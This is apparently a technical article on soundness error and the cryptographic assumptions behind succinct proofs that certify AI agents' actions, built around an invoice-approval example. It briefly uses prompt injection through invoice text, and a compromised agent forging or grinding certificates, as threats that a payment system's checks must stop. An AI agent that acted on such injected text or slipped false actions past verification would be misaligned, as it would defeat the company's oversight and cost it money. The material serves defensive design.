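# Soundness error and the assumptions behind succinct proofs that certify AI agent actions

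## What a certificate for an agent's action claims

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by booking flights, approving invoices or deploying code. Another party's system usually has to accept the action. If the agent signs its request, a valid signature shows which key the request came from, and a log lets an auditor reconstruct later what happened. Neither shows, before the action takes effect, that it follows the rules the parties agreed on.

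A succinct proof can fill that gap. It is a short string, sometimes only a few hundred bytes, that a computer can check much faster than it could redo the computation behind the claim. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach such proofs to their actions. A certificate consists of the proof and identifiers of the policy, verifier key and parameters that the receiving system should check it against. The soundness error is an upper bound on the probability that the receiving system accepts a false claim from a cheating sender. This bound holds only under certain assumptions, some of which are much better founded than others.

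Suppose a company's purchasing agent is about to approve an invoice for 8,400 pounds. Company policy allows this if the amount is at most 10,000 pounds, the supplier is on the approved list and two managers have signed off. The payment system, which releases the money, has no reason to trust the agent. The agent may have a bug, or someone may have hidden instructions in the invoice's text that made the agent act against the company's interests (a prompt injection).

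### Statement and witness

The agent, or a service acting for it, is the prover, and the payment system is the verifier. The statement is the public claim the prover wants to establish. The witness is the data that make the claim true, which the prover holds and may keep private. The relation R is a yes-or-no test on a statement and a witness. A statement x is true if R(x, w) holds for some witness w. For the invoice, the statement, witness and relation are as follows.

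- Statement x: the policy version, the invoice number, the supplier's number, the amount of 8,400 pounds, and two short hashes that serve as fingerprints, one of the approved supplier list and one of the list of managers' public keys.
- Witness w: the supplier's entry in the list, the data linking that entry to the fingerprint, two signatures on this invoice, and the public keys of the two managers who made them.

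R(x, w) holds when the amount is between 1 and 10,000, the entry belongs to the list with that fingerprint, and the signatures are valid under two different keys from the managers' list.

The agent might send a proof, instead of sending w and letting the payment system run the test, because the test is long or because w contains private information. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the payment system could learn that two managers signed without learning which two. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for a similar case, in which a trading agent proves that a retail client's order is under a cap without revealing the amount. Zero knowledge protects the prover's data but gives the verifier no extra assurance, and Gabbay treats it as optional.

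### Completeness and soundness error

A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement and a valid witness gets the verifier to accept. If completeness fails, a good invoice goes unpaid. Soundness covers the opposite mistake, and it is the one that loses money. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard survey of the field, gives the definition for a live exchange in which the verifier tosses coins to choose its questions. The system has soundness error ε if, for every false statement x and every cheating prover P*,

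Pr[ the verifier accepts x after talking to P* ] ≤ ε,

where the probability is over the verifier's coin tosses.

Because of the word "every", the definition requires no assumption about how often agents cheat or how clever they are. The only randomness in it is the verifier's. For the same reason, ε is not the probability that an accepted invoice breaks the policy. That probability also depends on how many false claims arrive.

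Textbook definitions require only a soundness error ε of at most 1/3, because repeating the exchange reduces the error. Thaler writes that in practice designers choose parameters that make it far smaller, for instance below 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about 3 in 10³⁹.

A succinct proof system accepts some soundness error ε because it reduces the work of checking through spot checks that the prover cannot foresee. If the verifier required ε = 0, its random coins would be of no use. The prover could work out the questions in advance and write down the whole conversation, leaving an ordinary written proof that someone has to check in full.

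### Why a short proof is only an argument

The definition above allows the cheating prover unlimited computing power. Cryptographers, when speaking strictly, use the word "proof" only for systems that are sound against such a prover. They call a system an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. In an argument, the verifier may accept "proofs" of false statements, as long as finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

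Succinctness requires the weaker notion of soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) calls a system succinct when the verifier's running time is at most a fixed polynomial in the security parameter, the length of the statement, and the logarithm of the time it takes to check the witness directly. The logarithm makes these systems attractive. If the direct check grows from a million steps to a billion, its base-2 logarithm grows only from about 20 to about 30. But the paper cites earlier results showing that a system sound against unlimited provers cannot offer any non-trivial saving of this sort unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false. Succinct systems of this kind are therefore called arguments rather than proofs, as in the name SNARK, which stands for succinct non-interactive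 argument of knowledge.

There is very likely some string that the payment system would accept as a certificate for an invoice of 84,000 pounds, and the company relies on nobody being able to find it. An error bound for a succinct certificate is therefore incomplete without the attacker's computing budget and the problem that the attacker is assumed to be unable to solve within that budget.

In a non-interactive system, the verifier or someone it trusts publishes a reference string ahead of time, and the prover may read it before choosing what to prove. Soundness for a statement fixed beforehand does not cover this case. A certificate scheme for agents needs a stronger requirement, adaptive soundness, because the agent decides which action to propose. Bitansky and colleagues include this requirement in their definition.

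### When a witness always exists

Soundness rules out proofs of false statements, but it helps little with the clause about the two managers. A signature is a string that passes a public test. For any document and any working key pair, such a string exists, because the holder of the private key could produce it. The statement "there are two valid managers' signatures on this invoice" is therefore true of every invoice, including one that no manager has ever seen. Even a perfectly sound proof of that statement doesn't show that the agent has the signatures, which is what the payment system needs to check.

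The supplier clause has the same defect. A hash compresses a long list into a short fingerprint, so many different lists share each fingerprint, and one of them may well contain a fraudster's account. Bitansky and colleagues give the example of a client who keeps only the hash of a database and asks an untrusted worker to compute on the database. The client gains little from knowing that some database with that hash gives the reported answer. Even the amount clause has this defect if the agent hides the amount in a Pedersen commitment, the kind Gopalakrishna uses, because someone with enough computing power can open any such commitment to any value.

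Knowledge soundness fixes this. It requires an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, that can interact repeatedly with any prover that convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability and obtain a valid witness from it, also with non-negligible probability. Thaler explains that this shows the prover knows a witness because the extractor is efficient and starts without one, so the prover could have computed for itself whatever the extractor obtains.

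An extractor can recover the witness, even though zero knowledge prevents the verifier from doing so, because the extractor can rewind the prover. In Schnorr's protocol, a proof of knowledge of a secret key, the prover holds a secret s and has published g^s, where g is a fixed element of a group in which nobody knows how to recover s from g^s. The prover picks a random r and sends g^r, the verifier replies with a random challenge e, and the prover answers z = r + e·s. The verifier checks that g^z equals g^r · (g^s)^e. It sees only one answer, in which r masks s. An extractor returns the prover to the moment after it sent g^r, gives it a different challenge e′ and gets z′ = r + e′·s. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for s gives s = (z − z′)/(e − e′). The extractor is only part of the security proof, and nobody runs it when an invoice comes in.

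In the invoice example, suppose an agent convinces the payment system without the managers having signed. The agent and the extractor together would then form an efficient program that forges the managers' signatures, which a good signature scheme makes infeasible. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) accordingly defines its authorisation proof as a proof of knowledge, with the agent's own secret key as part of the witness. Gabbay's paper instead states the verified claim as the existence of a witness, so anyone implementing its proposal for a policy with signatures or hashes has to choose a proof system with knowledge soundness.

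### From a policy to a polynomial

Gabbay starts from a policy written as a predicate in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "equals" and "for all". Proof systems work on polynomial equations, so the paper gives rules that turn each predicate into a polynomial expression. A value of 0 for this expression means valid, and any positive value means invalid.

| Piece of the policy | Rule | Invoice example |
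|---|---|---|
| t equals t′ | (t − t′)² | supplier s is number 31: (s − 31)² |
| φ or ψ | multiply the two values | s is 12 or 31: (s − 12)² · (s − 31)² |
| φ and ψ | add the two values | amount clause plus supplier clause |
| φ for every entry in a table | add the values over all entries | every sign-off names this invoice |
| range check | 0 if all entries are within the bound, otherwise 1 | amount below 10,001 |

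Suppose the approved list is short enough to write straight into the policy and contains suppliers 12, 31 and 57. The supplier clause becomes

(s − 12)² · (s − 31)² · (s − 57)² = 0.

If the invoice comes from supplier 31, the middle factor is 0, so the product is 0. Supplier 40 gives 28² · 9² · 17² = 18,352,656, so the clause fails. A list of ten thousand suppliers would need ten thousand factors, which is one reason to put a fingerprint in the statement instead.

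The amount clause falls under the last rule in the table. The policy demands 0 < amount and amount < 10,001, and for 8,400 both checks return 0. For 10,400 the second check returns 1. This rule defines its value by cases, though, and a proof system needs actual equations. A common way to get them is to write the difference 10,000 − amount in binary. With fourteen binary digits b₀ to b₁₃ in the witness, Gabbay's rules for "equals", "or" and "and" give

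(10,000 − amount − Σ 2ⁱbᵢ)² + Σ bᵢ²(bᵢ − 1)² = 0.

The second sum forces every bᵢ to be 0 or 1. For 8,400 the difference is 1,600 = 1,024 + 512 + 64, so the prover satisfies the constraints by setting b₁₀, b₉ and b₆ to 1 and the rest to 0. For 10,400 the difference is −400, which no choice of binary digits can produce. The lower bound needs its own digits, because otherwise an invoice for −5,000 pounds would pass, since its difference of 15,000 also fits into fourteen binary digits.

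The rules work because every expression they produce is at least 0. A sum of these expressions is therefore 0 only if every term is 0, which matches "and", while a product is 0 exactly when at least one factor is 0, which matches "or". Gabbay uses this to prove that a predicate is valid if and only if its translation equals 0. The theorem is exact and involves no probability or attacker. ε applies only when a prover has to convince someone else that the expression equals 0.

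The argument depends on using ordinary numbers, whose squares are never negative. It fails in the many proof systems that calculate modulo a prime. For example, modulo 5, 1² + 2² = 0 although neither term is 0. A compiler for such a system must encode "and" differently, for example by keeping the constraints separate. Gabbay says that the published rules favour exposition over implementation and that a practical compiler would use other encodings. One candidate for the underlying proof system is Zinc, which works with integers.

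These constraints test for evidence as well as truth. In one of Gabbay's examples, each column of a table holds a, b, aᵇ and a pointer to the column with the previous step of the calculation. A single column holding 2, 2 and 4 is arithmetically correct but fails because the supporting column for 2¹ = 2 is missing. Likewise, an invoice that two managers approved over the telephone may comply with the spirit of the policy but still get no certificate.

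### The certificate and the check

Gabbay writes a certificate as a tuple:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π).

For the invoice, policyID identifies the predicate and the version of the compiler that translated it, and action is "approve invoice so-and-so for 8,400 pounds". The field pub holds the remaining public data, such as the two fingerprints. The verifier key vk and the hash of the system parameters determine which test the payment system should run, and π is the proof itself. The procedure has four steps.

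1. The policy's author, or the operator of the system, fixes the predicate.
2. A compiler turns it, together with the public data of the action, into an algebraic relation.
3. The agent or its helper produces π, a proof that some witness satisfies the relation.
4. The receiving system checks π with the approved key and refuses the action if the check fails.

The key in the last step must be an approved one, because a payment system that used whatever key arrived in the certificate would let the agent choose the rules it was checked against. Gopalakrishna's gateway guards against the same attack by having a governance team sign every policy. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register its own policy with a cap of 2³¹ and comply with it.

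Gabbay's tuple has no field for the agent's identity or for freshness, although pub could carry both. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández include both in the statement, which consists of an identifier for the agent, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, the policy's identifier, a one-time number and a time. They explain that another agent can reuse a proof that does not bind the agent, and that a proof made for one invoice can authorise another if it does not bind the request. The one-time number lets the payment system refuse a certificate it has already honoured, so that it does not pay the same 8,400 pounds twice. Their prototype leaves out the context hash.

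### Relation to proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, is a well-known earlier form of this idea. An untrusted supplier ships a program with a formal proof that it satisfies the customer's safety policy, and the customer's machine checks the proof before running the program. Gabbay describes the new proposal as a cryptographic, succinct and optionally zero-knowledge analogue. Proof-carrying code needs access to the program's code, whereas the certificate concerns one action and places no conditions on how the agent works internally. This suits agents built on language models, because nobody can currently write a formal proof about everything such a model will do.

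A succinct certificate gives a weaker kind of certainty than the older kind of formal proof, because it has a soundness error and relies on an assumption about hard problems, neither of which is involved in checking the older kind. Gabbay's scheme is also related to the zkVM, a proof system for the execution of ordinary compiled programs, but it skips the program and compiles the policy directly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) stays closer to the older approach. Its agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that a requested operation preserves the agreed constraints in every case its model allows, and a component called the Airlock checks the proof before the operation can run.

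Gabbay's paper proves a theorem about the translation and gives a plan for the rest. It reports no running system or benchmarks, and it leaves measurements across different proof systems to future work. Gopalakrishna measured something much narrower: a proof that one 32-bit number is under a threshold took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. The supplier and sign-off clauses would need considerably more machinery.

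### What an accepted certificate leaves open

According to Gabbay, the certificate does not prove that the policy was wise, that the compiler has no bugs, or that someone governed the proof system's parameters properly. Under an unwise policy, a supplier who is owed 16,800 pounds can send two invoices for 8,400, and both will get valid certificates. If the policy's author wrote "two signatures" and forgot "by different managers", one manager can sign twice. A compiler bug can cause the same kind of harm even when the policy is well written, as the invoice for −5,000 pounds suggests. Gabbay says that mathematics cannot close the gap between the written policy and what the company wants, and leaves it to governance and review.

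The data are another weak point because, as Gopalakrishna points out, a proof about a committed number ties the claim to the commitment, not to the company's actual records. An agent that misreads 84,000 as 8,400, or is induced to, can produce a valid proof about the wrong number. Gopalakrishna addresses this by combining the proof with an attestation from secure hardware that a specific program read the value. This has so far been tested only with a mock attestation authority. The system does not include proofs of model inference, so it cannot show which model made the decision.

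Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate evidence that a request satisfies a policy from evidence of what the machine did afterwards, and they leave the link between the two as an open problem. For example, the payment system could check a certificate for one invoice and, through a fault of its own, pay another. The system also has to refuse by default any payment without a certificate. Gopalakrishna points out that no proof system will stop an agent that can reach the payment interface by another route.

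## Soundness error in a live exchange between prover and verifier

In a live exchange, the payment system sends the agent random questions, called challenges, and waits for each answer before sending the next question. The soundness error of this exchange can be calculated by counting, without assuming that any problem is hard to solve. Most of the error comes from the chance that a random point falls where a wrong polynomial takes the right value, or that a spot check misses the faulty entries of a long table.

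### Testing whether two polynomials are equal

Proof systems usually calculate in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The simplest fields are the remainders modulo a prime. Let q be the number of elements in the field.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points of the field. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and every point a where they agree is a root of it. Each root contributes a factor X − a, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d such factors. Modulo 7, for example, X² and X + 2 have the difference X² − X − 2 = (X − 2)(X − 6), so they agree only at 2, where both equal 4, and at 6, where both equal 1.

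This gives a cheap test. The verifier picks a random point r of the field and compares the two values there. Equal polynomials always pass, and different ones pass with probability at most

d/q.

Suppose the payment system and the agent each hold a list of 2²⁰ invoice amounts, about a million, and must check whether the lists are identical. If the agent has changed one amount, comparing one random entry exposes the change with a probability of only one in a million. But each party can treat its list as the values of a polynomial at 2²⁰ agreed points. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 2²⁰ fits each list, so changing one amount gives a different polynomial. The two polynomials then agree at fewer than 2²⁰ points in the field. If the field has about 2⁶⁴ elements, comparing them at one random point misses the change with probability at most 2²⁰/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁴, or one in 18 trillion. With about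 2¹²⁴ elements, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁴, or one in 2 × 10³¹.

Doubling the length of the list doubles the error, and a larger field reduces it. This is a problem for provers that save time by calculating with 31-bit numbers, because a random point from a field that small would give an error of 2²⁰/2³¹, or one in 2,048. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, analyses the usual remedy. The prover calculates modulo the 31-bit prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, but the verifier draws its challenges from an extension field, whose elements are quadruples of numbers modulo p with a suitable rule for multiplication. That field has p⁴ elements, about 2¹²⁴, and Kim proves that p⁴ is the denominator in the error bound.

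### The sum-check protocol

Gabbay's translation turns "every entry in the table satisfies this clause" into a sum over all entries that must equal 0. The verifier would save no work if it had to add up a million terms itself. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets it check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds of messages with the prover.

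The entries are numbered in binary, so n bits x₁, …, xₙ identify one entry. Let f be a polynomial in n variables whose value at those bits is the term for that entry, and let d be the highest power of any single variable in f. The prover claims that the terms add up to C.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. If it is honest, g₁(X) is the sum of f(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all values 0 and 1 of the remaining variables.
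2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = C. It then sends a random field element r₁.
3. The prover now has to show that the terms f(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) add up to g₁(r₁). This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer, so the two parties repeat the procedure with g₂ and r₂, and so on.
4. When no variables are left, the verifier computes f(r₁, …, rₙ) for itself and accepts if the result equals gₙ(rₙ).

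*SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates the protocol with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. The four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true total is 4. Suppose a cheating prover claims 5.

| Stage | Honest polynomial | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5, passes | r₁ = 5 |
| Round 2 | X + 5 | 2X | 0 + 2 = 2, and 3·5 + 1 = 2 modulo 7, passes | r₂ = 3 |
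| End | f(5, 3) = 1 | 2·3 = 6 | 6 is not 1, rejects | none |

In round 1 the prover cannot send the honest polynomial 2X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, not the claimed total. It has to send a different line, which meets the honest one in at most one point, here X = 0. If the verifier had picked r₁ = 0, the claim for round 2 would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on and been accepted. Since r₁ was 5, the prover had to defend another false claim, that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 2, when it is 4. Its second line meets the honest one only at X = 5, so the verifier would accept only if r₂ = 5.

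The prover's chance of success was therefore 1/7 + 6/7 · 1/7 = 13/49, about 27 per cent. In general, a false claim leads to another false claim unless the challenge falls on one of at most d points where the prover's polynomial agrees with the honest one. There are n challenges, so the soundness error is at most

nd/q.

For the example, the bound is 2/7, or 14/49. This is slightly higher than the exact probability because the bound counts twice the 1/49 chance that both challenges favour the prover. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) refines the standard bound for this reason, but the difference hardly matters in a field of realistic size.

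The degree check in step 2 is essential. Without it, the prover in the example could add 1 − X⁶ to the honest polynomial. Modulo 7, this equals 1 at X = 0 and 0 at the other six points. The total rises from 4 to 5, as the prover wants, and the altered polynomial still agrees with the honest one at six of the seven points.

For a sum over 2²⁰ entries, a realistic size, with d = 3, the error is at most 60/q, or about 2⁻¹¹⁸ in the field with 2¹²⁴ elements. The earlier test on a list of the same length had a larger error, about 2⁻¹⁰⁴, because a polynomial in one variable needs a degree nearly as large as the list's length. The error bound here grows with n, which increases only with the logarithm of that length. The prover sends 20 polynomials with four coefficients each, about 1,240 bytes.

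Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check every step of the proof of this bound. Such a check is useful even for a theorem more than thirty years old, because published error bounds are sometimes wrong. Their paper lists several flawed analyses of proof systems, including one that understated the system's cheating probability. Their version of the bound uses the total degree of f, the largest sum of exponents in any term, but they note that the highest degree in a single variable, as used above, gives a tighter result.

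The counting argument also assumes exact arithmetic, but AI models usually run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded at every step. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues present a version of the protocol that proves a total is approximately right. Its soundness error depends on the size of the verifier's tolerance relative to the error in the prover's claim, so it catches large errors more reliably than small ones.

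### Chaining sum-checks through a circuit

A sum-check verifies a single sum. To check a longer computation, the verifier can use the GKR protocol (named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum), which represents the computation as a layered circuit. Each sum-check reduces a claim about one layer's values to a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains.

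Kim applies GKR to a sparse Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that could supply the fingerprint of the approved supplier list in the invoice example. For a circuit with 2^s outputs, in which layer i reads 2^(sᵢ) values, the error is at most

(s + Σ (8sᵢ + 1)) / q.

The 8sᵢ term is again the sum-check bound, for 2sᵢ variables with degree at most 4 in each. For a circuit of 100 layers that each read 2²⁰ values, with 2¹⁰ outputs, the numerator is 10 + 100 · 161 = 16,110, a little under 2¹⁴, so the error is about 2⁻¹¹⁰ in the larger field. The hundred sum-checks together lose about seven more bits of soundness than one such sum-check alone.

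A valid witness very likely exists for almost any claim about such a tree, so Kim's bound concerns the particular witness that the prover sent before the first challenge. If that witness is invalid, the verifier accepts with at most the stated probability. The bound needs no extractor because the verifier reads the whole input openly. But the theorem assumes that the circuit includes every intended constraint. Kim notes that if the compiler omits a check, a prover can convince the verifier of a weaker statement than the intended one with probability one, and changing the field does not help.

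This recent work has a single author, who discloses that AI systems drafted the manuscript and its proofs under his direction. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the bound for the chain of layers, but the last step to the actual verifier is proved only on paper.

### Reed–Solomon tables

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier computing f at one random point. For a policy check, f depends on the witness, which a succinct verifier should avoid reading in full. One solution is for the prover to write the witness into a long table and for the verifier to read only a few entries.

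The prover first encodes the data so that a small change in the data alters most of the table. Without this encoding, one false entry among a million would almost certainly escape notice. A Reed–Solomon code uses k data values to define a polynomial of degree below k and lists the polynomial's values at N points, where N is larger than k. The rate of the code is ρ = k/N, so at rate 1/8 the table is eight times as long as the data.

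Modulo 7, the data values 3 and 5 determine the line 2X + 3, which takes these values at X = 0 and X = 1. The table of its values at all seven points is 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3X + 3 and the table becomes 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, 0, which differs from the original in six of the seven entries.

Two different polynomials of degree below k agree on at most k − 1 of the N points, so two different valid tables differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their entries. At rate ρ = 1/8, that is more than seven entries in eight.

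### Spot checks

A cheating prover need not write a valid table at all. It could start from a valid one and change some entries to suit its false claim. Let δ be the fraction of entries in which its table differs from the nearest valid one, and suppose for the moment that the verifier recognises a wrong entry whenever it reads one. Each random query then misses with probability at most 1 − δ, and t independent queries all miss with probability at most

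(1 − δ)^t.

The number of queries depends strongly on δ.

| Fraction δ of wrong entries | Queries for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|
| one entry in 2²⁰ | about 73 million |
| 1/100 | 6,897 |
| 1/4 | 241 |
| 1/2 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 50 |

In the first row the verifier would do better to read the whole table, which has only about a million entries. In the other rows the number of queries needed does not depend on the table's length. For δ = 1/2, a hundred queries are enough whether the table has a thousand entries or a billion.

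Recognising a wrong entry is harder than it looks from the formula. Any k entries fit some polynomial of degree below k, so a verifier that reads k entries or fewer can't tell a valid table from random numbers without further messages from the prover. In FRI (from "Fast Reed–Solomon"), a widely used protocol, the prover helps by repeatedly folding the table to half its length.

Take the polynomial 3 + 2X + 5X² + X³ modulo 17, listed at the eight points ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8. The prover separates the even powers from the odd ones, which gives the two shorter polynomials 3 + 5Y and 2 + Y, where Y stands for X². The verifier sends a random challenge, say 4, and the prover combines them into

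(3 + 5Y) + 4(2 + Y) = 11 + 9Y.

It lists this polynomial's values at the four distinct squares of the original points. Both the degree bound and the length have halved, so the rate is still 1/2. One more fold leaves a constant, which the verifier can read directly.

The verifier then checks that the prover folded correctly. It picks a random position, say 2, and reads the first table at 2 and −2, where the entries are 1 and 11. Half their sum is 6, the value of the even part at Y = 4. Half their difference, divided by 2, is also 6 modulo 17, the value of the odd part. The folded table should therefore contain 6 + 4 · 6 = 30, or 13 modulo 17, at position 4, and it does. The verifier follows the position through all the later tables in the same way. One test therefore takes about as many queries as there are folds.

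In *DEEP-FRI*, Ben-Sasson, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) proved that one such test accepts a table at distance δ with probability at most the larger of 1 − δ and the cube root of the rate ρ, apart from terms that vanish as the field grows. At rate 1/8 the cube root is 1/2. The theorem therefore gives the same bound for a table with three quarters of its entries wrong as for one with half wrong, and the verifier needs 100 tests instead of 50 for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For 2²⁰ data values at rate 1/8, the first table has 2²³ entries, and 100 tests of about 23 queries each read some 2,300 entries out of more than eight million. The size of δ that designers can count on in practice now depends on newer theorems and on conjectures.

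A lower rate pushes valid tables further apart, which allows a larger δ and fewer queries, but the prover has to compute a longer table.

### Adding up the errors

A cheating prover might get lucky at several points in a full protocol. *Codes on any Cayley Graph have an Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (2025) divides the error of FRI into two parts. In the commit phase, a folding challenge may happen to turn a table that is far from valid into one that is much closer. In the query phase, the tests may all miss the places where the tables are inconsistent.

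The verifier accepts a false claim only if at least one of these bad events happens. The union bound says that the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr[A or B] ≤ Pr[A] + Pr[B].

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent. This matters because a prover can choose its later messages based on earlier challenges. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) uses this bound to add up the soundness errors from the rounds of a sum-check.

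At these magnitudes, the total error is roughly equal to its largest term. A polynomial test with error 2⁻¹⁰⁴ and spot checks with error 2⁻¹⁰⁰ add up to about 2⁻⁹⁹·⁹. If the designer uses the field with 2⁶⁴ elements instead, the polynomial test alone contributes 2⁻⁴⁴, and the total cannot fall below that however many queries the verifier makes. A large number of spot checks therefore indicates a small total error only if the field is also large enough.

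### Repeating the exchange

Repetition reduces the error of any of these protocols. The verifier runs the exchange k times with fresh randomness and accepts only if every run succeeds. A cheating prover's chance of passing each run is at most ε, whatever it learned from earlier runs, so the error for all k runs is at most εᵏ. The verifier still accepts honest provers, because they pass every run of the protocols described here. If an honest prover may occasionally fail, the verifier can instead accept when enough of the runs succeed, as MIT explains, but it then needs more runs for the same error.

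Running a protocol with error 2⁻⁴⁴ three times reduces the error to 2⁻¹³², but triples the communication and the work for both sides. Starting from the textbook error of 1/3, it takes 81 runs to get below 2⁻¹²⁸. Designers therefore prefer to repeat only the weak step. The t queries of a spot check are one such repetition, and they add little overhead because they all use the same table. They don't reduce the error from the folding challenges, so if that error is too large, the protocol needs a larger field or has to repeat the folding part too.

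However, if the payment system lets a rejected agent try again, each attempt adds up to ε to the agent's total chance of getting a false claim accepted. A million attempts at ε = 2⁻⁴⁴ give a total chance of at most 2⁻²⁴, about one in 17 million. In a live exchange, the payment system detects every failure and can stop answering long before the millionth attempt.

### What the bounds require

None of these bounds depends on the prover's computing power. A prover with unlimited time still has to send its polynomial before it learns the challenge, and algebra determines the number of points at which a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one. This is as strong as evidence in cryptography gets. The remaining doubts are whether the theorem's proof is correct and whether the real exchange meets the theorem's conditions.

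The theorems require random challenges that the prover cannot predict. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues build this into their definition of an interactive proof by giving the randomness to the verifier alone. In the sum-check example, a prover that knows in advance that r₁ will be 5 can send 5X in the first round. The values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 5, and the value at 5 is 25, which is 4 modulo 7, the same value the honest polynomial gives. The prover can then answer honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier accepts the false total with certainty. A payment system that reused its challenges from one invoice to the next, or drew them from a poor random number generator, would be open to this attack even though the theorem is correct.

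Spot checks also require that the prover cannot change the table once it has seen the queries. Otherwise it could wait to see which positions are chosen and make up entries that pass every test. Ben-Sasson and colleagues build this condition into their model by giving the verifier oracle access, which means it can look up any entry of a fixed table without receiving the rest. The fixed table is also why a verifier that reads so little can be safe from a prover with unlimited computing power, although truly succinct proofs are always arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In practice, the table is stored on the agent's own machine, so the verifier cannot simply assume that it is fixed.

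An agent that sends its certificate as a single message meets neither condition on its own, because nobody sends it challenges and nobody else holds its table. Practical systems use hash functions to generate the challenges and commit the agent to its table, so the guarantee depends on the hash function as well as the algebra.

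## Turning the exchange into a certificate: hashed challenges and unlimited tries

In a certificate, a hash function has to supply the challenges and fix the agent's table. Its output is λ bits long, commonly 256, however long the input is. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same output. The algebra is the same as in the live exchange, but a cheating prover can now retry in private as often as its computers allow.

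### Committing to a table

A Merkle tree compresses a table into a single hash, the root. For a table with the four entries a, b, c and d, the prover hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

The prover fixes the root before it learns the query positions. If the verifier asks for the third entry, the prover sends c together with H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). The verifier recomputes the root from these three values and compares it with the root it already has. The prover would need a hash collision somewhere along this path to substitute another value for c. In the earlier FRI example the table had 2²³ entries, so each path contains 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

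Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, describe an attack that works when the table's entries are single bits and the hashes do not include an entry's position. A prover that finds one collision between a 0 and a 1 can reuse it everywhere in the table and answer every query with whichever bit the verifier would accept. Including the position in each hash prevents this reuse.

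### Hashing the conversation

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the conversation so far. Their transformation applies to protocols in which the verifier sends only random values, such as sum-check and FRI. *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, combines it with Merkle trees.

1. The prover hashes the statement x to get a starting value σ₀.
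2. It hashes x together with σ₀, and the result is the first challenge.
3. It computes the table that the protocol demands in reply, builds a Merkle tree over it, and hashes the root together with σ₀ to get σ₁.
4. It hashes x together with σ₁ to get the next challenge, and continues like this to the last round.
5. A final hash gives the positions at which the verifier will read the tables. The prover puts the roots, the last σ, the entries at those positions and their Merkle paths into the certificate.

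The payment system recomputes the challenges from the certificate, checks the paths, and runs the same tests as in the live exchange. Because each σ depends on the one before it, an agent that changes an early table gets new challenges in every later round. The statement must also go into the hash. Programmers sometimes leave part of it out, and OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six systems.

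### One challenge, many tries

A protocol with a single challenge and a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is secure enough for a live exchange, because each attempt to prove a false claim succeeds with probability at most one in 1.1 trillion and the payment system can block an agent that keeps failing.

The same error is too high for a certificate, because the agent can keep trying until a false proof passes. It prepares a false proof, computes the challenge, and runs the payment system's test. If the proof fails, the agent changes an irrelevant entry in its table, which changes the root and therefore the challenge, and tries again. Cryptographers call this grinding. When the error bound is tight, the agent needs about 2⁴⁰ tries on average. A machine making a billion tries per second would finish in about 18 minutes, and the payment system would see only the certificate that passes.

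To calculate what an attacker can achieve, cryptographers use the random oracle model. They treat the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can predict. In this model Ben-Sasson and colleagues bounded the chance of forgery for an attacker that makes T hash queries. For a protocol with one table and one round of spot checks with error ε, Chiesa and Yogev give their bound as

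T · ε + 4T² / 2^λ.

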